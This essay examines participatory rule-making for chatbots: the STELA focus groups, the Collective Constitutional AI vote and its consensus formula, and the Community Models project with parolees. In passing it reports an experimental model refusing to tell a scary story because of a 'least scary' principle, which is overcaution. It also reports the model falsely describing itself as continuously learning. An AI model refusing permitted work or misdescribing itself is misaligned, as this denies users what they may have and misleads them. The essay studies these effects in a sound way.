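Rules are for behaviour and a model gets its facts elsewhere, so a rule may not need to contain a fact about schools. But it could have kept the general form of the participant's point, for instance by telling the chatbot to include the decisions of governments and other institutions whenever it explains a gap between racial groups. That rule would be about as short as the rule on nuance, and a rater would find it easier to check.

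Developers have a practical reason to prefer general wording. Sparrow's annotators considered a different rule for each conversation they produced, so Glaese and colleagues made every rule short and understandable without other context. STELA's rules have much the same form, but someone then has to supply the missing context. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) argues that judging an answer against a vague principle can itself be a value judgement, and so takes some of the power to set norms away from the public. If a rater thinks that "socio-economic factors" fully explains the digital divide, a rule about nuance will not change the rating, because the rater still relies on the same concepts as before anyone consulted the participants.

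Bergman and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing earlier findings that overly generic rules leave raters to work out the meaning and lead to poor agreement. They suggest adding participants' reasoning to the raters' guidelines. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) goes further and proposes a constitution whose context-dependent principles come from the reasons people give for their preferences.

Some specific concepts did make it into the rules. One rule from the Latino group is that the chatbot should avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants, and one from the African American group is that it should not infer race from skin colour. However, the first rule closely resembles a theme that the experts had supplied before the sessions began, so it is unclear whether the participants introduced it.

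In another remark from the Latino group, a participant imagined asking a chatbot about the United States and hearing that it is the world's most powerful country but has a reputation for gun violence and a regressive stance on human rights. The participant said this would be "very strange", and the point was that chatbots do describe other cultures this way. The idea would have made a good test, since a developer could check any description of a country by asking whether the chatbot would describe the US in the same way. The nearest rules in the article forbid prejudice for or against a group and denigrating language about its culture, but a description can follow both rules and still dwell on a country's failings.

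Before finalizing the rules, the researchers recruited four experts on identity-based harms to check them. Each expert received one group's rules with quotations from the participants, and commented on whether the rules were clear and faithful. This check was worthwhile, but it could catch only the losses that the experts noticed. The article describes no step in which participants saw the rules.

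### How the rules differed from developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their list with three that developers published: the 57 principles in Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, Sparrow's 23 rules, and 11 rules for Meta's Llama 2. Two of the authors sorted the rules from all four lists into ten categories, and a rule could count in more than one. STELA's 38 rules received 47 category labels, and the percentages are shares of those labels.

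| Category | STELA | Claude (2023) | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Considerate | 12.8% | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Formal | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% |
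| Rights-respecting | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Deferential | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

"Humble" covers rules against being presumptuous or too certain, and "deferential" covers rules that put humanity's interests above the chatbot's own. Developers cared most about preventing harmful output, while the focus groups wanted fair treatment, sources, context and some admission of doubt. The contrast on harm is even greater if we count rules instead of labels, since all eleven of the Llama 2 rules concerned harmlessness but only five of STELA's 38 did.

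The choice of conversations could explain much of this. People who spend ninety minutes on subtly slanted answers about the wage gap or the digital divide will ask for fairer and fuller answers, but they have little reason to demand a ban on threats, since they haven't seen any. The article observes that existential risk and the right to privacy never came up in the sessions, but few people would have raised existential risk in response to conversations about insulting or stereotyping particular groups.

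The boundaries between the categories also exaggerate the difference on impartiality. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the old principles required Claude, for example, to choose the least racist or sexist response, so the zero doesn't mean that Anthropic had overlooked prejudice. Bergman and colleagues put STELA's rule against racial and religious prejudice under "impartial", but they also include freedom from discrimination in "rights-respecting" and harmful stereotypes in their definition of "harmless". Similar concerns could therefore fall in three different rows of the table.

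Bergman and colleagues tentatively explain what the participants wanted. Women and people of colour in the US routinely find that others ignore their experiences and challenge them as knowers, they write, so these groups may be especially keen for chatbots not to do the same. This explanation is plausible and fits the scholarship conversation well. But the study had no focus groups of people without a history of marginalization, and white men who read the same conversations might also have asked for citations and less certainty. The differences among the four groups are just as tentative, since most amount to two or three rules from around ten people.

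All three developer lists are now out of date. Glaese and colleagues did not intend Sparrow's list to be complete and wrote that it needed substantial expansion before real-world use. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's list of standalone principles with a long document that explains its guidance, because it believed models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should by default be "unbiased and even-handed" on political and social topics, and should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The 0% for impartiality therefore no longer describes Claude.

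There is no sign that STELA caused this change. Anthropic's announcement mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no focus groups. The new format might still suit material like STELA's better than the old one did, because a document with long explanations has room for a sentence about what states provide to Black schools.

### A second review, for law and human rights

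After the experts had checked the rules for faithfulness, a separate review assessed the whole list against trust and safety practice, legal standards and human rights. Because this review "was not designed in deference to the participants' preferences", Bergman and colleagues left its recommendations out of the published rules and the comparison with developers.

Its influence appears in the discussion section, where STELA says that people do not always have the most ethical preferences and that rules based only on public input might conflict with human rights or the law. The researchers' consultations with experts had revealed some of these tensions. STELA argues that deferring to experts in such cases is less participatory but may be "a necessary corrective".

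The worry is reasonable, because a focus group could endorse a rule that harms another minority, and a company can't promise to follow it regardless. But the discussion gives no example of a rule that caused a conflict, so readers can't judge whether the experts were protecting someone's rights or the company's interests. Legal standards and trust and safety practice can involve either. Bergman and colleagues suggest going back to the communities, deferring to other stakeholders, or both, but they don't propose a procedure for resolving such conflicts. A company that adopted the rules could review them this way in private, and the participants couldn't know which of their rules it had removed.

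### The case for the method, and the missing test

Bergman and colleagues favor focus groups mainly because discussion exposes people to other views, helps them understand their own and brings out their reasons, while a survey records a preference. The objections to the scholarship and digital divide answers support this, since a score of two out of seven would not have shown what people objected to. The method therefore seems to have worked well for finding concepts, and the losses came later, when the researchers wrote the rules.

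Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participation was limited. The process was not fully deliberative, because participants did not have to reach a consensus, and not fully participatory, because they did not use the chatbot, propose rules or have full control over the study's materials. The researchers also acknowledge that 44 people in one country, discussing conversations chosen for them, will have left gaps. They recommend giving participants more say over the sample conversations and the rules, and repeating the process with other communities. They don't know how many groups would be enough, or what to do when groups want incompatible things.

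Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the 38 rules, and no later work appears to have done so. They leave open whether rules made with community input reduce harm any better than developers' rules do. DeepMind already had most of what it needed to test this. Annotators for its chatbot Sparrow took one rule at a time, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. Glaese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these judgements and used it, together with ordinary preference ratings, to train Sparrow, which then broke its rules in 8% of such attempts. The same procedure with STELA's rules would have produced a second chatbot, and the African American participants could have compared how the two explained the digital divide.

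## A constitution from the general public: Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic trained a chatbot on rules from members of the public, which the STELA researchers had not done. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that runs public consultations on AI, asked about a thousand Americans for rules and turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution. They then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) say they believe the project produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

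The participants represented American adults in general, not any marginalized community. How such a process counts votes mostly determines what happens to a minority's concerns.

### A thousand voters, three buttons

A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which its tools didn't cover. The researchers also chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, to protect privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. As a result, the published analysis can't show how any marginalized group voted.

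Huang and colleagues invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it. In pilots without this filter, participants submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than theirs.

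Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on one-sentence statements. They could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. The researchers chose 21 initial statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements.

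That is at most about 140 votes per statement on average. A community that makes up 1% of the population would have had about ten people in the sample, and only one or two of them would have voted on a typical statement. Voters also could not ask each other what a statement meant. Carmita Wood and the women she met needed long conversations to find the term "sexual harassment", and Polis did not allow such conversations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that letting participants deliberate could have produced a more reflective result.

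### How group-aware consensus works

The researchers took Polis's opinion groups into account when ranking statements, rather than ranking them by total support. To find these groups, Polis treats each participant's votes as a row of numbers, reduces the row to a point on a two-dimensional map, and looks for clusters of nearby points. In this case it found two. *Opinion Groups*, a page from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, defines the groups as subsets of participants who tend to agree with each other. An opinion group therefore needn't match any social group, and the members of a small community may be scattered across several.

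Each statement then gets a score for group-aware consensus, which depends on its support in every opinion group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a slightly different name for the same measure, explains the calculation. For each group, take

(agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

and multiply the results together. The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes a score of one half and make little difference once there are many votes.

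Suppose two groups, of 900 and 100 people, all vote on a principle. If 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one support it, the principle scores 811/902 × 11/102, or about 0.10.

| Invented principle | Large group | Small group | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with the majority only | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.10 |
| Important to the minority | 40% | 95% | 45.5% | 0.38 |
| Bland | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |

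A simple majority vote would adopt the first principle with 82% support. Group-aware consensus, which was designed to prevent a tyranny of the majority, blocks it and even ranks the minority's principle above it. The bland principle easily ranks first. The minority's principle scores only 0.38, and the small group can't raise that much by itself because nearly all its members already support the principle. The group can keep out principles it dislikes, but it can't get its own into the text without persuading most of the large group.

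The formula also treats "pass" like "disagree", since only agreements raise the score. Someone pointed this out on the Polis issue tracker on GitHub and suggested counting a pass as a fraction of a disagreement, such as half. The minority's principle scores 0.38 whether the 60% of the large group who didn't support it rejected it or pressed "pass / unsure" because they had never come across the concept. This matters for epistemic injustice because it puts a concept at a disadvantage when only one group has it, which is one of the situations Goetze distinguished.

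To decide how many public statements to include, the researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. Keeping the two texts similar in length and density made it more likely that the training would work without changes. The cut-off score was 0.723, a little above the median of 0.70. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% support in each to reach that score. The number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution therefore determined how much agreement a statement needed to enter the public one.

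### The statements that split the participants

Participants agreed with each other on most statements. Huang and colleagues measured division with an index that runs from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when equal numbers agree and disagree. The median statement scored 0.25.

The news site Democracy Technologies reports that two statements clearly divided the opinion groups. "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" had 56% for and 25% against. A statement that the AI should actively address and rectify historical injustices and systemic biases had 58% for and 27% against. Both score 0.69 on the index, and neither entered the constitution despite majority support.

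Low overall support was also an obstacle. A group-aware score can't be higher than the support in the least favourable group, so it can't be higher than overall support either, apart from the small correction in the formula. A statement with 56% support could never have reached 0.723, however Polis drew the groups. Ranking by total support would also have left out both statements, because at least half of the 275 had 70% support or more. A text containing only the most popular statements will omit a principle like this under either method.

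Both statements came from the researchers' 21 examples, not from the participants. The second refers to the AI's "decision-making algorithms", an odd phrase to use about a chatbot, and some voters may have liked the aim but disliked the wording. The result is weak evidence of how people would have voted on a principle that a marginalized community had written about something specific, such as the caste insults that concerned the Uli activists.

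Huang and colleagues think their examples did not materially affect the final text, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. However, at least nine of the 21 examples are recognisable in it, including those on torture, human equality, and racist or sexist remarks. The researchers had marked eight as potentially controversial, and only one of those, on conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the constitution. The other seven were left out regardless of political leaning. They included the two on marginalization and injustice, one on protecting free speech even when it is offensive, and one on putting individual liberty before collective welfare.

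Another of the eight asked the AI to respect non-Western perspectives. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not harming or offending people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the two constitutions together, and the public one has no equivalent principles. A few developers had included a protection for people outside the United States that a vote among Americans did not produce.

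The public constitution instructs the model to treat everyone equally well, to avoid racism and sexism, and to encourage acceptance of people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. The statement about marginalized communities would instead put some people's needs first. Some people may have voted against it because they thought equal treatment was the better principle.

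### Why a shared model might need shared principles

Supporters of the method can reply that people of every political view use the same chatbot, so nearly all of them should be able to accept its principles. Huang and colleagues consider broad consensus crucial for legitimacy because it makes groups less likely to reject the result. Minorities also have a reason to want a high bar, since if 56% support were enough, a principle hostile to them could pass too. And a community that wants more than the common text can write its own, as some groups later did in the Community Models project. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) presents developers' ability to tailor the method to specific communities as one of its strengths.

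This is a good argument against imposing a disputed principle on everyone, but a weaker one for leaving the principle out, because people will ask a chatbot about slavery or land rights whether or not its constitution mentions historical injustice. The chatbot's answers then depend on the public constitution's more general principles, such as preferring facts to opinion and giving balanced information that reflects all sides. As with STELA's rule on multiple perspectives, applying these principles requires a judgement about what counts as a fact and what is only one side. The voters left this judgement open, so it is made during training by the model that grades answers.

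A single AI grader may also interpret principles narrowly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) suggests that such a grader will probably apply a principle's core meaning more consistently than human reviewers, but reviewers with different backgrounds might better represent its full range of meanings and the unusual cases. If "respect" means something particular in one community, a consistent grader could get it wrong every time.

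The votes might also have been different if the researchers had asked the question differently. Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI* describes research, based on the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people were more likely to choose AI principles that favoured the worse off when they did not know whether they themselves were advantaged or disadvantaged. The Polis voters knew their own position in society, so some of the opposition to prioritizing marginalized communities may have come from people who expected to lose by it.

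### From statements to instructions

The training method needs principles in the form "Choose the response that…", so the researchers reworded every statement they kept. They also merged similar statements, with three people working separately and then resolving their disagreements. Most edits were light. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

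Merging changed the meaning of some statements. One participant wrote that AI should only be used as a tool for good, which restricts the people who use it. The researchers combined this with two other statements into a principle that the AI should aim at what is good and benefit people, which restricts only the AI. An appendix lists the original statements beside the merged ones, but the entry for the principle on accepting different types of people repeats, apparently by mistake, two statements about asking users for clarification. Readers therefore can't check in the paper what participants said about diversity, though the team did publish its data.

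The final text has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, and about half the ideas overlap. The public text has more about impartiality, and over half of its principles encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's focuses more on discouraging bad behaviour. Several of the public principles, such as choosing the response that is "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities", are so vague that the grader has to supply the content, so it isn't surprising that they reached a consensus.

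The principle on disability shows the method at its best. The researchers merged three statements from participants into a principle favouring responses that are understanding of, and adaptable, accessible and flexible to, people with disabilities. Anthropic's constitution had no close match. This concern about a disadvantaged group entered the public constitution because nearly everyone supported it, although nobody recorded whether disabled people had proposed it.

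### What the public constitution changed

Anthropic trained two models, which Huang and colleagues call the Public model and the Standard model. Both were the same size as Claude Instant, Anthropic's smaller commercial model at the time. The company used the same data, settings, number of training steps and random seed for both, and changed only the constitution.

The two models' abilities were practically identical. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, the Public model scored 72.3% and the Standard model 72.4%. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Public model scored 85.6% and the Standard model 85.2%. Human raters found them equally helpful but slightly favoured the Standard model on harmlessness, by 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe this difference as only just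 statistically significant.

The researchers measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions whose context doesn't contain the answer. An item might mention a disabled and a non-disabled job applicant and ask which one was incompetent. A biased model picks the answer that fits the stereotype. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model on all nine dimensions tested: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, calls the difference "clear but small" and reports that disability had one of the largest reductions.

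Huang and colleagues suggest that the accessibility principle may explain the result for disability. Greater caution could explain the results for all nine dimensions. The public constitution includes a principle against giving information without high confidence that it is valid, and the right answer to a BBQ question with too little context is that nobody can tell. The Public model also declined to answer political survey questions more often than the Standard model. Such caution is useful because it lowers a bias score, but it doesn't require the model to learn anything about disability or race. BBQ measures whether a model repeats stereotypes, and a model could pass it without using any concept supplied by a marginalized community.

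*Beyond Preferences* also gives a reason to be careful with such scores. It compares two models trained from the same base model on different constitutions. Their BBQ results were almost identical, but their answers to 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour differed far more. The researchers judged that 37% of one model's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% of the other's. Although they classified the answers themselves, the gap is large enough to suggest that a constitution can have effects that a standard bias test misses.

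In Anthropic's experiment, too, some of the clearest effects appeared in individual conversations. Two of the public principles had effects that voters probably didn't want. The first was to choose the response that is "least scary". Whoever proposed it may only have meant that a chatbot shouldn't frighten people, but the Public model refused to tell a scary story, while the Standard model told one. The second was to favour answers that indicate learning from mistakes and improvement. When asked if it could learn new things, the Public model enthusiastically described itself as continuously learning and improving, while the Standard model correctly said that new information did not change it.

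Other examples are less convincing. Two of the researchers, who had read both constitutions, wrote prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use. In one prompt, they asked each model whether it agreed with the principle about high confidence. Huang and colleagues count the Public model's reply as agreement because it begins with an endorsement of accurate information. But the reply also includes a warning that withholding or qualifying information merely because of lower confidence could limit transparency, which is close to an argument against the principle.

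Anthropic also admits that it probably made a mistake by training both models on the same prompts, because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of them. A principle about disability, for example, can hardly influence training if no prompt leads to answers in which disability matters. Early versions of both models also apologised for being harmful when a user just typed "hey", until the team reduced the weight of the harmlessness data. The team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the inventors of Constitutional AI, which suggests how hard it would be for a community to do this alone. The Public model was an experiment, and Anthropic did not release it.

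### Whether models follow the principles

Neither BBQ nor the raters' scores measured how well the Public model followed its 75 principles, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way to measure this. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it one principle at a time, using Anthropic's 58 principles. They trained a small open model, based on Llama 3, on principles drawn at random from that list. The trained model and the original then answered the same 300 prompts, and for each principle another copy of Llama 3 chose the answer that fitted the principle better.

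Averaged over all 58 principles, the trained model won 45.5% of comparisons. It would have won 50% if the training had no effect, so by its own constitution it did slightly worse than before. It won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on not posing as a medical authority, but only 29% on universal equality and protection from discrimination. The four principles about non-Western and less industrialized cultures, which have no equivalent in the public text, were among the ten it followed best, at 56% to 58%.

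In general, the model did better with principles that told it what to avoid than with positive, abstract ones. If that holds for larger models, a public constitution that mostly describes good qualities may be less effective than one that describes what to avoid. But Kyrychenko and colleagues used a model with only eight billion parameters, simplified training that left out the critique and revision stage, and a judge no more capable than the model it was judging. Their result is a reason to test each principle separately, but it doesn't show that Claude ignores its constitution.

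*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), a more recent Anthropic study, reports that training older Claude models on documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well, improved their conduct in situations quite unlike the training material. Training a model directly on cases resembling a test raised its score on that test, but it did no better in separate audits. Similarly, a model that has learned to avoid stereotypes about disabled job applicants might still plan a day out for a wheelchair user without checking for steps. A community might therefore get more from explaining its reasons and telling stories about its experience than from listing one-line instructions, though the study did not test this with a community's own text.

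## Constitutions written by small communities: the Community Models project

After its experiment with Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) built a version of the method that a small group can use without training anything. The *CIP Q3 Update* of 2024 introduced it as Community Models, a tool for groups with a clear use for an AI they had shaped themselves. CIP's *2024* explains that the organisation expected the market to provide AI for individuals, companies and nation states, but not for communities.

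The Collective Intelligence Project published the results a year later in *Community Models*, a blog post of 18 November 2025. The post concentrates on Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and people returning from long prison sentences. All three groups finished constitutions, but their members made little use of the chatbots based on them.

### Rules the model reads while it answers

A community first gives its model a name, a goal and a few initial principles. Members then propose more principles and vote on one another's in Polis, the voting site from the American experiment, and the tool keeps those with high support in every opinion group. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI (OSCCAI)*, the public description of the code, the software generates a constitution from the results, and users can then refine it.

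When someone asks the finished chatbot a question, the model goes through four steps:

1. It analyses the question against the constitution.
2. It drafts an answer.
3. It checks the draft against the principles.
4. It revises the draft before showing it to the user.

This resembles the critique and revision stage of Constitutional AI, except that nobody trains the model on the revised answers. In a May 2025 interview on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Divya Siddarth, the organisation's executive director, talked about fine-tuning models for communities, but the post and the code's description include no training step.

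A community can revise its constitution in an afternoon, and the people returning from prison had reached version three of their model. Communities have less control over the underlying model that interprets the constitution. The code needs an access key for Anthropic's commercial models, which Anthropic can change or withdraw.

### What a principle can add to a model

The method suits cases where the model already has a concept but leaves it out of its answers. A large model's training text will have included the term "skin hunger", the distress of going without touch. The model is still unlikely to mention touch when someone who has just left prison asks for help settling into a city, but a principle can prompt it to do so.

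If the model lacks the concept, the text has to explain it so that the model can apply it, at least to the cases the explanation covers. If a principle merely names the concept, the model may apply it wrongly, and step three won't catch the mistake because the same model checks the draft and still lacks the concept. The Sri Lankan journalists, for example, wanted advice on data protection that fitted Sri Lankan law. If the model has little or outdated information about that law, comparing the draft with a principle about Sri Lankan law won't improve the draft.

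There is some evidence of this problem from Sri Lanka. The organisation and local civil society groups tested chatbots on practical civic questions before the country's 2025 local elections. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied local context. The models didn't go through the four steps, and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that a model can make little use of relevant information in its prompt. The same review describes language models as fragile and prone to bias when they judge answers, as they do in step three.

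### Three communities and their texts

The journalists, who cover technology policy, wanted a model that was fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English and could explain what AI policy would mean for different parts of Sri Lankan society. A constitution can't improve a model's Sinhala, though it can tell the model to answer in it. Besides data protection, the journalists' constitution emphasised knowledge of local government and explaining technical ideas with local examples.

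The Nigerian influencers work in fields from fashion to technology and together reach millions of followers. They asked for an assistant that would warn them about ethical red lines on privacy and misinformation, respect Nigeria's varied cultural and religious norms, and recommend local, community-driven solutions before outside intervention. They are already heard at home, but they have had little say in how American companies' models describe Nigeria. Their instruction to recommend local solutions first is specific enough for a model to follow if it knows what those solutions are.

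The third group, the Second Life Project, runs shared houses in San Francisco. MIT Solve's *The Second Life Project* describes residents who have returned from life sentences and live with people who have never been to prison. Many of the former prisoners were children when they went in, and they often served more than twenty years.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* lists 22 models, including these three. Some are clearly experiments, such as the model with the highest version number, which imitates the film director David Lynch. The library describes each community but does not include its constitution, so the outline of the three constitutions comes from the organisation's summary. A second copy of the library also lists each group's aims, and Second Life's entry is by far the most detailed.

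### What the people returning from prison knew

Second Life's members wanted a safe place to ask questions. The therapists available to them work for the parole department and may pass on what they hear to a member's parole agent. Members said the advice they received often put them at risk. Other formerly incarcerated people also distrust official help. Writing in Inquest, members of the Ahimsa Collective who were formerly incarcerated and run housing in the San Francisco Bay Area argue that existing reentry housing puts control and authority ahead of basic human needs.

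Members also wanted advice that took account of extreme isolation, skin hunger and post-incarceration syndrome. Post-incarceration syndrome is a name for lasting psychological effects of long imprisonment, such as constant wariness and trouble making everyday decisions, though it isn't an official psychiatric diagnosis. Ideas about gender had changed while members were in prison, so they also wanted somewhere to ask about pronouns without offending anyone. Unlike the other requests, this one was for help learning concepts that outsiders already had, which an ordinary chatbot can probably provide.

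The group asked Claude and ChatGPT how to reintegrate after a life sentence and what to do about a drunk-driving charge while on life parole. Both chatbots gave boilerplate similar to what the parole department already provided. The entry ends with an instruction, in capitals, to always recommend contacting a lawyer before the parole officer.

It is less clear who wrote the entry. It refers to the community as "they" and to the people testing the chatbots as "we", so a facilitator may have drafted it. But the knowledge clearly came from the community. Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, told the podcast that the model relied on the personal wisdom of community leaders, including things a web search would not find. The broadcaster KQED reports that Agnew had also helped a group rent and buy two communal houses in San Francisco that suit people on parole, and these may well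 be Second Life's.

### One question, two answers

The following answers to the drunk-driving question are illustrations, not model outputs. Someone on life parole has left prison but remains under supervision and can be sent back for breaking its conditions.

An ordinary chatbot might advise the person to contact the parole officer at once and be honest about what happened. It might also suggest finding a lawyer, attending every court date, joining an alcohol programme and seeing a therapist from the parole department to help with the stress. This advice is kind and sounds responsible.

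With Second Life's principles, step three should find two faults in that draft. It puts the parole officer before the lawyer, and it sends the person to a therapist who may report the conversation. The revised answer might read:

*Call a lawyer before you discuss this with anyone else, and say straight away that you are on life parole. If you can't afford one, ask for the public defender. Find out how soon you have to report the arrest and what you should say when you do. Don't miss that deadline. Until you have had that advice, be careful about discussing the drinking with anyone who reports to your parole agent, which can include a therapist the department provides. After years inside, an arrest can bring back the fear of losing everything. If there is someone at home you trust, ask them to stay with you while you make the calls.*

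The facts of the case are the same, but the order of the calls and the warning about the therapist could affect whether the person goes back to prison. In *Minnesota v. Murphy* (1984), the US Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use a man's confession to his probation officer. The officer asked because a counsellor in the man's treatment programme had passed on what he had said there. The law on when people under supervision can refuse to answer is complicated enough that *Federal Probation*, a journal for officers who supervise them, published an updated legal guide by Stephen Vance in 2011.

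A model could also apply the principle badly. A Canadian on life parole, whose remarks appear on openparliament.ca, said he had to notify his parole officer of any contact with the police, even at a roadside check. Conditions in California may differ, but a parolee who took "lawyer first" to mean "say nothing" could break parole by following it. Parolees may also need their officer's permission for ordinary things such as moving house, which would be harder if a model always insisted on a lawyer first. The members presumably understand these limits, but the model will apply them only if the text states them or the model can infer them.

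The Collective Intelligence Project believes outside expert panels were unlikely to find a need like this one. That seems too strong, since a criminal defence lawyer would give much the same advice about whom to call. Fewer outsiders would know that the official therapist may not be safe to confide in, or that members have reason to be careful with the parole officer, whom standard advice treats as a helper. An expert who had never been on parole could easily miss how much those two facts matter together.

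No published comparison shows how the finished model answered the two test questions. The organisation lists side-by-side demonstrations among possible next steps for others. There is good evidence that the community contributed something the chatbots had left out, but not yet that the constitution reliably brought it into the model's answers.

### Why members didn't use the models

The post says that the people who made the constitutions often didn't use the models much, though it gives no usage figures. It offers several explanations. One is that people can prompt a chatbot themselves. A journalist who wants a Sri Lankan example can ask for one, and commercial models keep getting better at adapting to individual users. Another is that most people use AI alone, so a community's model loses its appeal once it seems less useful than ChatGPT.

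This explanation fits the journalists and influencers, who use digital tools for a living, better than it fits the Second Life group. That group's test questions already mentioned the life sentence, the parole and the city, but still got generic answers. To get the answer illustrated above, a user would have to know to ask whether the therapist reports to the parole agent, and someone who knows that needs the advice less. Agnew made the related point in the podcast interview that people who prompt well get a closely tailored experience, while others may be left behind.

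Another explanation is that people agreed on abstract values before they had identified concrete needs, though this can't be the main reason Second Life's members stayed away. Second Life had started from failed answers, and its rule about lawyers is concrete. Still, it is easier to agree that a chatbot should be respectful than to say where current chatbots fail, and the organisation now recommends starting with questions that ChatGPT consistently gets wrong for a community. *Using Radical Co-Design to Create and Develop a Technology-Based Solution* (Jarldorn and Emery) describes an Australian project in which formerly incarcerated women helped design a chatbot called LindaBot. The problems it describes include practical tasks such as getting formal identification.

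Distribution is a better candidate, because members had to visit a separate website and remember to go back to it. The chatbot Nova needs no new habit of that kind. In *My Dad Is in Prison*, Jones (2026) explains that he built an AI tool his father could reach from his tablet in a Missouri prison. The Prison Journalism Project reports that Nova works in any prison that uses Securus's phone and messaging systems. The roommate of the article's writer, who was about to go home, asked Nova about jobs and the cost of living in Kansas City, and planned to call again for a mock interview. Both sources are personal accounts, one of them by the founder, and neither involves a community constitution. They suggest that people will use a fairly ordinary chatbot if it is available on a device they already have.

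The post doesn't discuss trust, which could matter more to people on parole than to the other two groups. Siddarth said on the podcast that conversations remain private and only the steering is collective, and the chat page in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Second Life* keeps the history in the user's browser. But a parole agent who searches the phone could still read it. People who have learned that a therapist's office isn't private may hesitate to tell a website about a drunk-driving charge. Nova wouldn't solve this, because a prison phone company's system isn't the safe place that Second Life's members wanted.

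### Whom would a parole office's model need to understand?

The organisation concluded that collective rules matter most where an institution imposes a system that no individual can control. Its examples are a school district's AI tutor, a hospital's triage system and a court's case-management tool. A student can't fix the district's tutor by writing a better prompt, because the district has set the rules. Siddarth similarly argues that personal assistants may learn what one person wants, but somebody still has to decide the trade-offs when groups conflict.

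Second Life is a good test of this. Suppose a parole office adopts a model to summarise files and recommend a response when someone misses an appointment. For twenty-five years, guards told one parolee when to eat, sleep and walk down a corridor. Now he has to plan a journey with two buses, and he panics and goes home. A model without the concept of post-incarceration syndrome may record a refusal to comply. He never sees its prompt, so he can't correct it. The organisation's conclusion looks right in this case, and the community's concept would do more good in the office's system than in a chatbot that the community's members already agree with.

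A parole office would be much less likely to accept the rule about lawyers. It wants to hear about an arrest early, so it has little reason to run a model that tells people to speak to a lawyer first. A wider vote might not help either. If parole agents took part and formed their own opinion group, they could block the principle, because it needs support in every group. Second Life could adopt it because its own members voted. The organisation's best example of community knowledge might therefore be lost in the kind of institution where the organisation says such knowledge matters most.

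People on parole seem to need both an adviser that the parole office doesn't run and some influence over the model that it does run. The office's model would also have to understand the parole agents who act on its recommendations, and victims, who may want to know that the office takes a missed appointment seriously. The Community Models software can't settle whether the office would have to obey anyone's constitution.

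Shared rules are also useful outside institutions. In *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream*, Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues (2025) studied volunteers on the Dutch Wikipedia who worked out what they meant by article quality while developing an AI model of it. No authority imposed the system on them. They needed a common standard because they worked on the same encyclopedia, whereas Second Life's members mostly needed advice about their own lives.

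### Different owners for different uses

A month before the post appeared, Peter and Devlin (2025) argued in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that the right form of participation depends on the use. They argue that companies that align models control which kinds of knowledge the models reproduce, which strengthens the companies' existing power. Inviting more people to contribute doesn't change that if the company still decides what to do with their contributions. They note that after the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Anthropic adopted only one publicly voted principle in its later models.

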